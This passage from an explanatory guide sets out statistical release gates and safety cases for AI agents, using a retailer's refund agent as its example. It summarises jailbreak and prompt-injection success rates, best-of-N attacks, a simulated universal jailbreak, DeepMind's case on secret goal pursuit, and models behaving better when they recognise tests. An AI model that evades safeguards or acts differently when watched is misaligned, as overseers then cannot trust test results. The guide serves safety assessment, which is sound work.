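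A team that sees no success in 149 attacks can say with 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below 2%. This means that an agent with a rate of 2% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that an agent that passed has a 95% chance of having a rate below 2%. Singh (2026) makes the same point about certificates based on tests like this one in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*.

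The difference can be large. Suppose that of every 100 agents submitted for testing, 10 have a rate of 0.1% and 90 have a rate just above 2%. About 8.6 of the good agents and 4.4 of the bad ones pass, so about a third of the agents that pass don't meet the threshold. If most of the submitted agents were good, hardly any of those that passed the same test would be bad.

An owner who wants a probability that an agent is safe has to start with a prior probability and update it with the test results. A run of 149 attacks with no successes is about 17 times as likely if attacks succeed 0.1% of the time as if they succeed 2% of the time. If those were the only two possible rates, it would take 240 attacks without a success to reach the ratio of 100 in Kaur's rule.

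### An attacker who keeps trying

So far p has been the chance that one attempt works. An attacker who makes k independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each try has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 tries succeeds is 64%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the retailer would need a success rate of about 0.1% per try, and confirming that rate would take roughly 2,900 attacks without a success.

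Repeated tries also distort comparisons between attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack was counted as successful on a request if at least one of 392 responses was harmful, while the older one got a single response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues then gave Llama 2, an older open model, plain harmful requests with no trick, 50 times each on a very random setting. They got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, close to the 88% that another study had reported for the best of 17 sophisticated attacks.

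Real tries are not independent, however, and the formula can be badly wrong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, which fit the formula fairly well at ten attempts but not at 100:

| Attempts | Measured success against Opus 4.5 | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
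| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The main reason is that some targets are much easier than others. Suppose an attack on one agent always works on one kind of refund request and never on the other 49. The average success rate for a single try is 2%, and trying the attack 50 times on each kind still breaks only 2% of the kinds. Now suppose the attack works on a second agent 2% of the time for every kind of request. The single-try average is the same, but 50 tries on each kind break about 64% of them.

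*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the success probability varies between requests and uses this to predict success rates at larger numbers of tries. In its model, the share of requests still unbroken after N tries shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where a small α means that many requests are very hard to break. Using 100 tries per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Fitting the same curve to the Opus 4.5 figures for 10 and 100 attempts gives an α of about 0.25 and predicts 79% at 1,000 attempts. This is only a rough illustration, since almost any curve can be fitted to two points.

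Their results also show that the number of tries can change which attack ranks higher. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another with a single try but better with 15.

Real attackers also learn from failures and reuse what works, so persistence is more dangerous than these figures suggest.

### Which attacks the result covers

The 149-attack calculation assumes that the testers drew their attacks at random from those the agent will face. A red team instead looks for the attacks most likely to work, then tries more of them. Its success rate may therefore be much higher than that of ordinary fraudsters, or lower than that of a more skilled thief.

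TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that a reported 3.77% success rate for hidden instructions against one version of GPT-5.6 applies to OpenAI's test environments and is not the probability of a breach in use. A test set can also contain the wrong requests. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics from a published test set and found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

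Running more attacks doesn't solve this problem. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, discusses 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection. By the 3/n rule, those failures would rule out a success rate above 0.05% for attackers of that kind. Willison still advises against using an agent where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. He is right, and no number of further tests with the same kind of attackers would measure that risk.

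The retailer can get a valid bound by collecting several thousand attacks from experts, automated attackers and past fraud, then drawing 149 at random and running them. The bound would apply to that collection, which may match next year's fraud well or poorly. The red team should still search freely, but its findings are better treated as a list of faults to fix than as an estimate of the failure rate.

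Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, work out what testers can prove when they choose each case in light of the last. These testers cannot estimate average performance, but they can test two other claims. The first is that the system meets its minimum on every sizeable group of inputs, which a single bad group refutes. The second is that their search will eventually find a bad group. Evidence against the second claim means that the system has passed this audit. It shows that the system meets its minimum on every sizeable group only if the testers are good enough to find a weakness whenever one exists, and a retailer can rarely be sure of that.

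### Related test cases

A set of 149 attacks can also amount to fewer tests if some are rewordings of others. Suppose the red team wrote 15 attacks and reworded each one nine times, making 150. If all ten versions of an attack always succeed or fail together, the retailer has in effect run 15 tests, and 15 failed attacks rule out only success rates above 18%.

Most tests fall somewhere in between. To estimate how many independent cases a test is equivalent to, survey statisticians divide the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the 150 attacks are equivalent to about 27 independent ones, enough to exclude success rates above roughly 11%. The correlation is hard to estimate from a test in which no attack succeeded, so a careful team will assume a high value or write more distinct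 attacks.

Singh notes that the separate actions or tokens in one run don't count as additional independent trials. An agent that takes 20 steps to refuse one bad refund has passed one test. Singh also excludes runs that end without a usable result from the count. Testers who record a crash as a failed attack would make an unreliable agent look secure.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

AgentAssay, the framework Bhardwaj published in March 2026, runs a scenario n times and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate. The verdict is pass if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, fail if the whole interval is below it, and inconclusive otherwise.

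Suppose the threshold is 85% and the agent gets 90% of its runs right. After 50 runs, the confidence interval is 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive because the interval includes the threshold. It is still inconclusive after 100 runs, when the lower end is 83%. The agent passes at 200 runs, when the lower end reaches 85%.

The user also sets α, the maximum chance of failing an agent that meets the threshold, and β, the maximum chance of passing one that falls short by a stated margin, δ. Bhardwaj's examples use 5% for α and 10% for β, so they tolerate false passes twice as often as false blocks. That suits a team checking routine updates, but a high-stakes gate should probably set β lower than α.

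The gate function combines the verdicts from all the scenarios with a measure of coverage, which is how many of the agent's tools, decision paths, states, extreme inputs and supported models the tests have exercised. It approves an agent that passes every scenario and reaches a minimum coverage, blocks one that fails any scenario, and sends the remaining cases to a person. An agent that passes every scenario but has been tested on only three of its ten tools could therefore still need human review.

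Bhardwaj lists attacks among the settings the experiments did not cover. The calculations also assume that runs are independent, which would not hold if a provider stored and reused answers to identical inputs or changed the model halfway through the test.

### Stopping early

A test with a fixed number of runs wastes some of them when the result is clear after 30. AgentAssay can use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each run, the tester calculates how many times likelier that result would be from a bad agent than from a good one, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total.

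Take a good agent that gets 90% right and a bad one that gets 80%, with α at 5% and β at 10%:

- A correct run adds ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118.
- A wrong run adds ln(0.20/0.10) = +0.693.
- The agent passes when the total falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25.
- It fails when the total rises to ln(0.90/0.05) = +2.89.

An agent that makes no mistakes passes after 20 runs, and each mistake adds about six correct runs to the number it needs. An agent that makes five mistakes in a row at the start fails. The test takes about 54 runs on average for an agent with a true success rate of either 90% or 80%, roughly half of what a fixed test with the same error limits would need. Bhardwaj's worked example gives 34 runs for the 80% agent, but the formula in the same paper gives 54. The error limits apply at those two rates, and an agent with a true success rate of 85% will pass about half the time.

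The savings Bhardwaj measured look better than this. Over ten combinations of model and task, sequential testing needed 22 runs instead of 100, a reduction of 78%. But every agent passed every run, so the experiment measured how quickly the test approves an agent that never fails, not whether it detects a drop in the pass rate.

AgentAssay also compares "behavioural fingerprints", such as which tools an agent uses and how much text it writes. This comparison detected changes with a reported power of 86% where comparing pass rates detected none. Bhardwaj had not yet run the planned experiments with deliberately damaged agents, so it is unclear how many of those changes would matter to users. The headline saving of 100% comes from analysing recorded runs instead of making new ones. As Bhardwaj acknowledges, a new version has no recorded runs, so its release gate still requires new ones.

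### Running a failed test again

Repeating a test until the agent passes makes the result unreliable. If just over 2% of attacks succeed against an agent, it has about a 5% chance of withstanding all 149 attacks in a test. If the team reruns the test with fresh attacks after every failure, the chance of at least one pass rises to 40% after ten tests and exceeds 50% at the fourteenth. This can happen without dishonesty. A team might blame a slow server for the first failure and an odd email for the second, and keep rerunning the test until it gets a pass a few weeks later.

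Extending a test is a milder version of the same mistake. Suppose the retailer plans 149 attacks, sees one succeed and then switches to the rule that allows one success in 236. An agent that 2% of attacks succeed against now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.5%.

An inconclusive verdict makes it tempting to run more tests and look again. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, note that looking at the data partway through invalidates the error guarantees of ordinary tests. According to Zhou and colleagues, a tester who runs an ordinary significance test after every observation, and stops at the first favourable result, is certain to get one eventually even if there is no real effect. A team that checked AgentAssay's interval at 50, 100 and 200 runs would have a higher error rate than one that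 checked only at 200.

Methods designed for repeated looks avoid this, and one of them works like a bet. The retailer starts with $1 and bets against the claim that its agent falls for at least 2% of attacks. It picks a lower rate that it hopes is true, say 0.5%. Each failed attack multiplies the stake by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015, and each successful one multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25. The agent passes if the stake reaches $20. If the agent's true rate is 2%, the bet is fair, and at higher rates the retailer loses money on average. An agent that falls for 2% or more of attacks therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of passing, however often the retailer looks and whenever it stops.

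This takes 198 attacks if none succeeds, compared with 149 for the fixed test, and each success adds about 91 more. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% needs about 370 attacks on average. But the retailer can check the stake every evening, continue after a success and stop as soon as the stake reaches $20. Singh and Zhou and colleagues both use tests of this kind, and the latter sometimes reached a conclusion in as few as 20 observations. Holmes and Walker get the same flexibility with a different method. At each step, they use the data so far to calculate how likely the planned full-size test is to reject the claim if the claim is true. They stop once that probability is high enough.

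The same problem arises on a small scale in automated workflows that check and revise their own output. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* treats each revision as another chance for a wrong answer to score well, and uses accumulated evidence to decide when to release the output.

A team that wants the option of only one retest can use a simpler method and split the 5% between the two tests. Two tests at 2.5% require 183 attacks each, and five tests at 1% require 228 each. A repaired agent is a new system and should get a new test, but fixing and retesting it twelve times also gives it twelve chances to pass by luck. The team should therefore test the final version with attacks that nobody used while repairing it.

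### The price of precision

A gate sometimes has to separate two rates that are close together, for example to show that a new version is no more than one percentage point worse than the old one. Singh calculates how expensive this is. In one of the study's simulations, robots working together broke a distance limit in 45% of calibration runs. Singh asked how many trials it would take to show that the rate was not slightly higher, using a test that passes a system at 45% at least 95% of the time and a system at the higher rate at most 0.625% of the time:

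| Rate to exclude | Minimum expected trials, with early stopping | Trials in a fixed test |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 56 | 105 |
| 55% | 230 | 428 |
| 50% | 923 | 1,711 |
| 47% | 5,747 | 10,658 |
| 46% | 22,942 | 42,559 |

With the 40 trials it had allotted, the study could not reliably have excluded 65%, and excluding 46% would have taken almost 600 times as many. Halving the margin δ roughly quadruples the number of trials needed, which grows with 1/δ². The middle column is a lower limit for any test with these error rates, whatever statistical method it uses.

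With the same error limits, separating an attack success rate of 1% from 2% takes at least 1,480 trials on average. This is far fewer than separating 45% from 46% takes, because results vary less when nearly every attack fails. But high-stakes thresholds are often much lower than 1%, and the number of trials needed then rises again. Carmakers have the same problem with the number of miles they need to drive to measure rare failures.

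It may be cheaper for the retailer to limit refunds to $50. It could then tolerate a much higher attack success rate, which far fewer tests can confirm. Even the largest test is evidence of behaviour only during the testing period, and Singh shows that an attacker who can wait may start afterwards.

### Many criteria at once

The retailer also has limits on leaked addresses, unauthorised approvals and several other failures. Requiring the agent to pass every test doesn't make false passes more common, because an agent that exceeds any one of these limits still has to pass the test for that limit, which it does at most 5% of the time.

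The chance of wrongly blocking a good agent grows with the number of tests. An agent that deserves to pass, and has a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, passes all of them only 36% of the time. Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction to limit these false blocks. With m scenarios, the smallest p-value must be no more than α/m to count as a failure, the next smallest no more than α/(m − 1), and so on until one exceeds its limit. This keeps the chance of any false failure at or below α, but also makes real failures harder to establish. For a criterion such as leaked medical records, a hospital might well prefer to skip the correction and accept more false blocks.

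Each test has to be stricter when any single pass counts as a result. If a vendor tests ten bad agents, each with a 5% chance of passing, and sells any that pass, the chance that at least one passes is 40%, the same as for one bad agent tested ten times. Singh's limit of 0.625% for each series of tests comes from dividing a 5% allowance among eight series. At that limit, meeting a 2% threshold requires 252 attacks without a success in each series, or 2,016 in all.

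### Correcting for the judge

These counts assume that somebody scored every attack correctly. If an automated judge did the scoring and its error rates are known, the retailer can correct the total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978 that epidemiologists apply to imperfect medical tests. Let the judge recognise a share s of the real successes (its sensitivity) and clear a share c of the real failures (its specificity). If it flags a share f of all attacks, the corrected attack success rate is

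(f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Suppose the red team makes 2,000 attacks and the judge flags 70 of them, or 3.5%, as successful. On a sample that people have also scored, the judge flagged 90 of 100 successful attacks and cleared 196 of 200 failed ones. The corrected rate is (0.035 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 1.7%, so the agent now seems to meet the 2% threshold, which it seemed to miss before the correction.

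The correction is large because successful attacks are rare. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of failed attacks will report a success rate of about 2% even when every attack fails. With these error rates, the judge overstates the attack success rate when the true rate is below 17% and understates it when the true rate is above that.

However, the retailer estimated the judge's error rates from only 300 examples. Lee and colleagues' confidence interval accounts for that uncertainty, and here it runs from 0 to about 4%, so the result is inconclusive. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because its denominator, s + c − 1, is then close to zero. When attacks rarely succeed, it is better to have people check every flagged attack (70 here, which takes an afternoon) and a random sample of the rest.

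The retailer should also remeasure the judge's errors when it changes the agent's model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge labels about 80% of the answers from each correctly. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured success rates are 46% for one and 60% for the other.

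## Arguing that a system is safe enough to release

If the refund agent withstands all 149 attacks, the retailer can be fairly confident that fewer than 2% of similar attacks will succeed. But the retailer needs to know whether fraud will cost it more than $10,000 a month. To conclude from the test that it won't, the retailer has to assume that next month's fraudsters will resemble the red team, that they will make no more than about 100 attempts, that no attempt will cost more than $5,000, and that customers will use the same version of the agent that the testers attacked. The test doesn't support any of these assumptions, so someone has to argue for them separately.

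### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case sets out this reasoning so that other people can check it. The author starts with a claim about the system in a stated setting, divides it into claims small enough to support with evidence, and explains why the evidence supports them. For the refund agent, the main claim would be that fraud costs at most $10,000 a month. One smaller claim is that at most 2% of attacks succeed. The evidence is the log of 149 failed attacks, and the argument is that the testers drew them at random from a collection covering every known kind of fraud. Safety engineers call a doubt that could undermine such an argument a defeater. For example, if the collection turned out to contain no forged receipts, the log would no longer support the claim, even though the log itself was accurate.

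Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Carmaking, healthcare and high-rise construction later adopted them. The British Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as one that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers who borrow the method sometimes leave out the argument. One published example attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why that evidence is enough.

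### The main arguments and what defeats them

*Safety Cases* (2024) divides the arguments available to AI developers into inability, control, trustworthiness, and deference to credible AI advisers. Developers' policies already include versions of the first three, along with the argument that a release adds little to existing risk.

The simplest argument is inability, meaning that the system cannot do the harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on this argument because the methods for testing capabilities were relatively well established. It also predicted that the argument would stop working as models improved. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

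Google DeepMind published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. It said a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running), and that tests suggested Gemini fell short. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, disputed both steps. They pointed out that severe harm doesn't always require stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code and lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended orders. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Knight's loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers count as severe, but the estimated damage from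 CrowdStrike's update was about $2 billion in Britain alone.

The reviewers judged the tests only weak evidence of what Gemini could do in real use, partly because DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could. An inability argument also goes out of date. It depends partly on the model lacking situational awareness, but that ability makes a model more useful, so its developer is working to add it.

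Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that safeguards prevent the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes this approach for misuse. A new attack or a safeguard that isn't working as the developer believes can defeat the argument. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the site ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The gap made the company's assessment of chemical and biological risk worse in retrospect. Red teaming measures the safeguards used in the test, so the developer also needs evidence that the same safeguards are running in the product.

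A developer can also argue that the model is able to do harm but is not disposed to. Good behaviour in millions of conversations is some evidence for this, but a model that recognises tests may behave better in them, and a few bad incidents can outweigh much good behaviour. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in 2026, citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The argument is also little help against misuse, because a model that faithfully follows instructions may follow instructions from a criminal.

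The marginal-risk argument is that releasing a system adds little to existing risk. It fails if the alternatives are weaker or harder to get, and even when it is sound, it doesn't show that the system is safe. If five companies offer equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore sets conditions for using the argument. If the company thinks industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on this argument, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of going ahead, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve.

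### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the safeguards argument for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The main claim is that the safeguarded assistant adds no more than a fixed amount of expected harm, T, measured for example in deaths per year.

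The developer first narrows the threat. Experts study capability test results and conclude that only one route to harm matters, in which novices with less than $30,000 spend at least two weeks on an attempt. The weakest assumption is that there is no other route. If the assistant also helps skilled teams, the later calculations will leave out the risk from them.

Next, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red teamers try to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer records how much time each person spends and how many requests they get answered. It also grades every answer from 0 to 1 by how helpful it is compared with the unguarded model's answer. Account bans would interrupt the test, so red teamers carry on after a ban, and the developer adds the time they would have needed to get a new account. A separate red team estimates that time by trying to get around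 the identity checks on new accounts.

Pay matters because a red team that wants the product to launch may not try very hard. In the example, contractors get a wage plus a bonus for breaking the safeguards, own no shares in the developer, and are dropped if they do much worse than the others. The developer then has to assume that the contractors are better at breaking the safeguards than the novices are. This is plausible when comparing one contractor with one novice, but thousands of people will look for weaknesses after release, and a novice only needs to copy what one of them posts online.

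The third step turns time into risk. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the harm from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of how long novices are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The expected annual harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant at all, and the difference is the harm that the assistant adds. Safeguards reduce it by slowing people down:

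p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q),

where r is the number of requests, Q is how many requests a novice makes per week with the unguarded model, and E(r) is the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. In other words, someone who loses eight weeks out of 20 to the safeguards gets only as far as an unguarded user gets in 12.

In an invented example, novices make ten attempts a year, each success would kill 100 people, and every novice gives up after 20 weeks. Without an assistant, 1% of attempts succeed. With an assistant that has no safeguards, the chance of success is 1.5% after 12 weeks, 3% after 16 and 5% after 20.

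| Situation | Chance of success | Expected deaths per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 10 | – |
| Safeguards cost eight weeks | 1.5% | 15 | 5 |
| Safeguards cost four weeks | 3% | 30 | 20 |
| Safeguards cost no time | 5% | 50 | 40 |

If T were ten deaths per year, the assistant would pass with eight weeks of delay and fail with four. So a red team half as fast as the real attackers could make an unacceptable product look acceptable.

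Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model and admit that some are false, though they argue that a developer can choose cautious values to compensate. The most doubtful assumption is probably that the number of attempts stays fixed. People who would never have tried an attack may do so if an assistant makes it look feasible. If attempts doubled to 20 a year, the assistant with eight weeks of delay would add 20 deaths instead of 5, as many as if the safeguards were half as good. Red teaming cannot measure the number of attempts, so experts have to estimate it.

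The last step covers the period after release. The red team keeps attacking, and the developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if it forecasts that the risk will exceed T. To test whether a month is soon enough, the researchers simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a trick that makes the model answer any request as if it had no safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed T because novices needed time to use what they learned. This delay is the step's weakest assumption, because a month would be far too long if somebody could do the damage in a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem.

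The finished safety case uses expert judgement as evidence at seven points. Its evidence that the developer will react in time and keep the safeguards running is mainly the developer's own written policy. The researchers call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The model is still more useful than a statement that the safeguards are "robust", because a critic can ask where the eight weeks came from and recalculate the risk with four.

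### No evidence of danger, or danger ruled out

Fifty failed attacks on the refund agent give no evidence that it exceeds the retailer's 2% limit, but they don't show that it meets the limit either. Whether to release the agent therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. It would pass if the retailer releases systems unless somebody shows they are dangerous, but not if the retailer requires evidence that they are safe.

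In October 2024, Anthropic replaced a list of tests fixed in advance with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold, which put more of the burden on the company. That case became harder to make as the models improved. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to argue strongly that it was high either. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

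A developer that cannot rule out that its model has crossed a threshold can act as if it has. Anthropic did so with its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI tightened controls on Astra in August 2026 when it could not rule out the Critical level. The safety argument then depends on the safeguards instead of the model's inability to cause harm, so the evidence that they work has to be much stronger. This is a sensible way to treat doubt inside a company, but Anthropic found that its own uncertainty gave competitors and governments only a weak reason to act.

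The other option is to keep the conclusion but admit less confidence in it. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 report still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before. The company's reason, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), is that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". METR (2026) had already found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

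Admitting to less confidence is honest, but the lower confidence should also affect the decision. If Kaur's rule requires the owner to be 99% sure that the system is safe, a fall in confidence from 99.5% to 98% should stop the release, even though many people would call the risk "low" in both cases. Requiring complete certainty would be too strict, since no finite number of tests can provide it and the gate would never open.

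### The documents that carry the argument

OpenAI divides the argument between its Capabilities Report and its Safeguards Report. Besides the threats, the safeguards and the residual risk, the Safeguards Report should include evidence of how well the safeguards work and any notable limitations of the information. The framework treats harm by a malicious user and harm by the model itself separately. For the model itself, OpenAI lists five claims that the report can make, with examples of evidence:

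| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The model cannot carry out the harm on its own | Tests of long tasks without human direction |
| It applies human values in new situations | Red teaming with hostile requests and environments, and its record in earlier deployments |
| It follows instructions, even vague ones | Large-scale use or realistic tests |
| People and monitoring systems would stop it | The share of harmful actions that monitors catch when red teamers play a hostile agent |
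| The system gives it no means of doing harm | Attempts to get around weaker versions of the security controls |

After reading the report, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones or a more limited release. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards because it can reuse safeguards from earlier releases. This saves a lot of work, but somebody has to check that the old evidence still applies to a more capable model.

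Anthropic's main document, the Risk Report, covers several models at once and comes out every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026, each report must describe which threats the company considered and why, what the models can do and how they behave, and what the safeguards are and how well they work. It must also assess the absolute risk that remains from each threat and overall, explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and give plans to monitor and reduce it.

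The report must also review changes to the safeguards since the previous report, goals the company missed, and decisions to use new models internally. This review is particularly valuable because it makes Anthropic check whether its previous report is still true. Staff draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and the Trust.

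Since the reports don't follow the release schedule, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only internally, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. The public may therefore not see the argument for internal use until after that use has begun.

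OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes applying the method earlier. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

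### When the decision comes first

A developer that has spent a year building a model usually wants to release it, and the people writing its safety case know this. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely approve what an organisation was going to do anyway. Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases are at risk of this because most of them start after development and argue that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that firing birds at it is only one of many checks. They want AI developers to start the safety case early enough to influence choices such as what data to train on. They also cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting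 evidence.

Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind's safety case had played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only a research exercise. If it was only research, DeepMind can't have used it to excuse the decision, but then outsiders don't know what argument the decision was based on.

One remedy is a written counter-case, which makes the best argument that the system is not safe enough. Barrett and colleagues wrote three against DeepMind's case. They argued that its tests could not establish that the model lacked the dangerous abilities, that people could not realistically oversee a system that works much faster than they do, and that testing the product is not enough without evidence about how the company develops and manages it. The review took six people about one day a week for three months, which is a long time for a company in a hurry to release a model.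 An internal team can start sooner. For its 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic (2025) had a Stress-Testing Team review the draft, including passages that were removed from the public version.

Fixing the criteria in advance helps here, as it does with any threshold. Clymer and colleagues require the developer to set T as a number and stay below it. Barrett and colleagues would also have the developer state what behaviour would invalidate the case. But good tests change quickly, which is why Anthropic gave up its fixed list in 2024. A developer could still fix the acceptable risk and the main defeaters early and choose the tests later.

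Barrett and colleagues also want developers to state how confident they are in the main claim, or at least which parts of the argument are weakest. They did not quantify their own judgements of DeepMind's evidence because the probabilities would have been too subjective. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that confidence figures can create an illusion of rigour, and proposes recording each defeater with its severity and the reason for including or dismissing it. Naming the weakest part is probably more useful than giving a percentage, because it can suggest what to do next. For example, if the number of attacks on the refund agent is a guess, its owner could start with a small share of customers and count the attacks.

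None of this helps if the owner doesn't understand the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) argues that a decision to release or hold a frontier model is well justified only if the person making it sufficiently understands the system, its setting and the reasons for thinking it safe. Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long, and a signature on a document of that length is weak evidence that the signer understands it. A better check would be to ask the owner, before signing, to explain from memory what would make the argument fail.

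## Running a gate in a company that deploys agents

Most companies that deploy agents build them on a model that somebody else trained. The retailer rents its model from a developer, writes the instructions, connects the tools and sets the permissions. It can't retrain the model or look inside it, but it controls everything around the model, including what the agent may do and when.

### Sorting agents by what they can reach

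The retailer first has to decide how thorough the gate should be. The agent's access is a better guide than the model's intelligence, because a brilliant model that only drafts replies for a clerk can't pay anyone, while a mediocre one connected to the payment system can. The retailer might sort its agents like this:

| What the agent can reach | Example | What the gate requires |
|---|---|---|
| Public information | Answers questions about opening hours | Automatic tests |
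| Private data, without changing or sending it | Summarises an order history for a clerk | Also tests for leaks and a manager's approval |
| Changes the company can undo | Moves a delivery date | Also red teaming and a rehearsed way back |
| Changes nobody can undo | Pays refunds, emails customers | Also a staged release and a named owner |

Combinations of permissions matter more than single permissions. An agent that can read emails from strangers, read the customer database and send email could leak the database on a stranger's instructions, so it belongs in the last row even if it never handles money.

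Companies also need to sort the individual actions their agents can take. *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides them by impact and reversibility into those an agent may take alone, those it must report and those it must get approved. AWS's *Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that asking a person to approve every action leads to rubber-stamping.

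### Fixing the criteria and the version

The retailer should write down its criteria before testing and file them with someone outside the team, such as its internal auditors. The criteria should specify how many attacks the red team will make, how many may succeed, which hard caps apply and what happens if the result is inconclusive.

The retailer then needs to tie the results to an exact version of the agent. It can list the model's version name, the prompt, the tools, the permissions and the data the agent consults, such as the returns policy, and calculate a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. If the deployment software blocks any combination of hashes that the gate hasn't approved, nobody can deploy an untested prompt. The agent's memory changes daily and has no stable hash, so the retailer should either wipe it between customers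 or include a poisoned memory in the tests.

The model is the weak point, because the retailer sees only its name. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, complains that no outsider can confirm that the system they are using is the one an inspector tested. Operating systems are often proprietary too, but Tang notes that they now normally have reproducible builds, with a hash for each component.

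Until developers offer something similar, the retailer can ask for a dated version instead of "the latest" and watch for changes. It could run 30 tickets with known answers through the support agent each day and raise an alarm at six or more errors. This test would have about a 90% chance of catching the agent's drop from 93% to 71% on the first day after the silent update. If errors are independent, it would raise a false alarm about once every two months.

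### Checks, sign-off and the record

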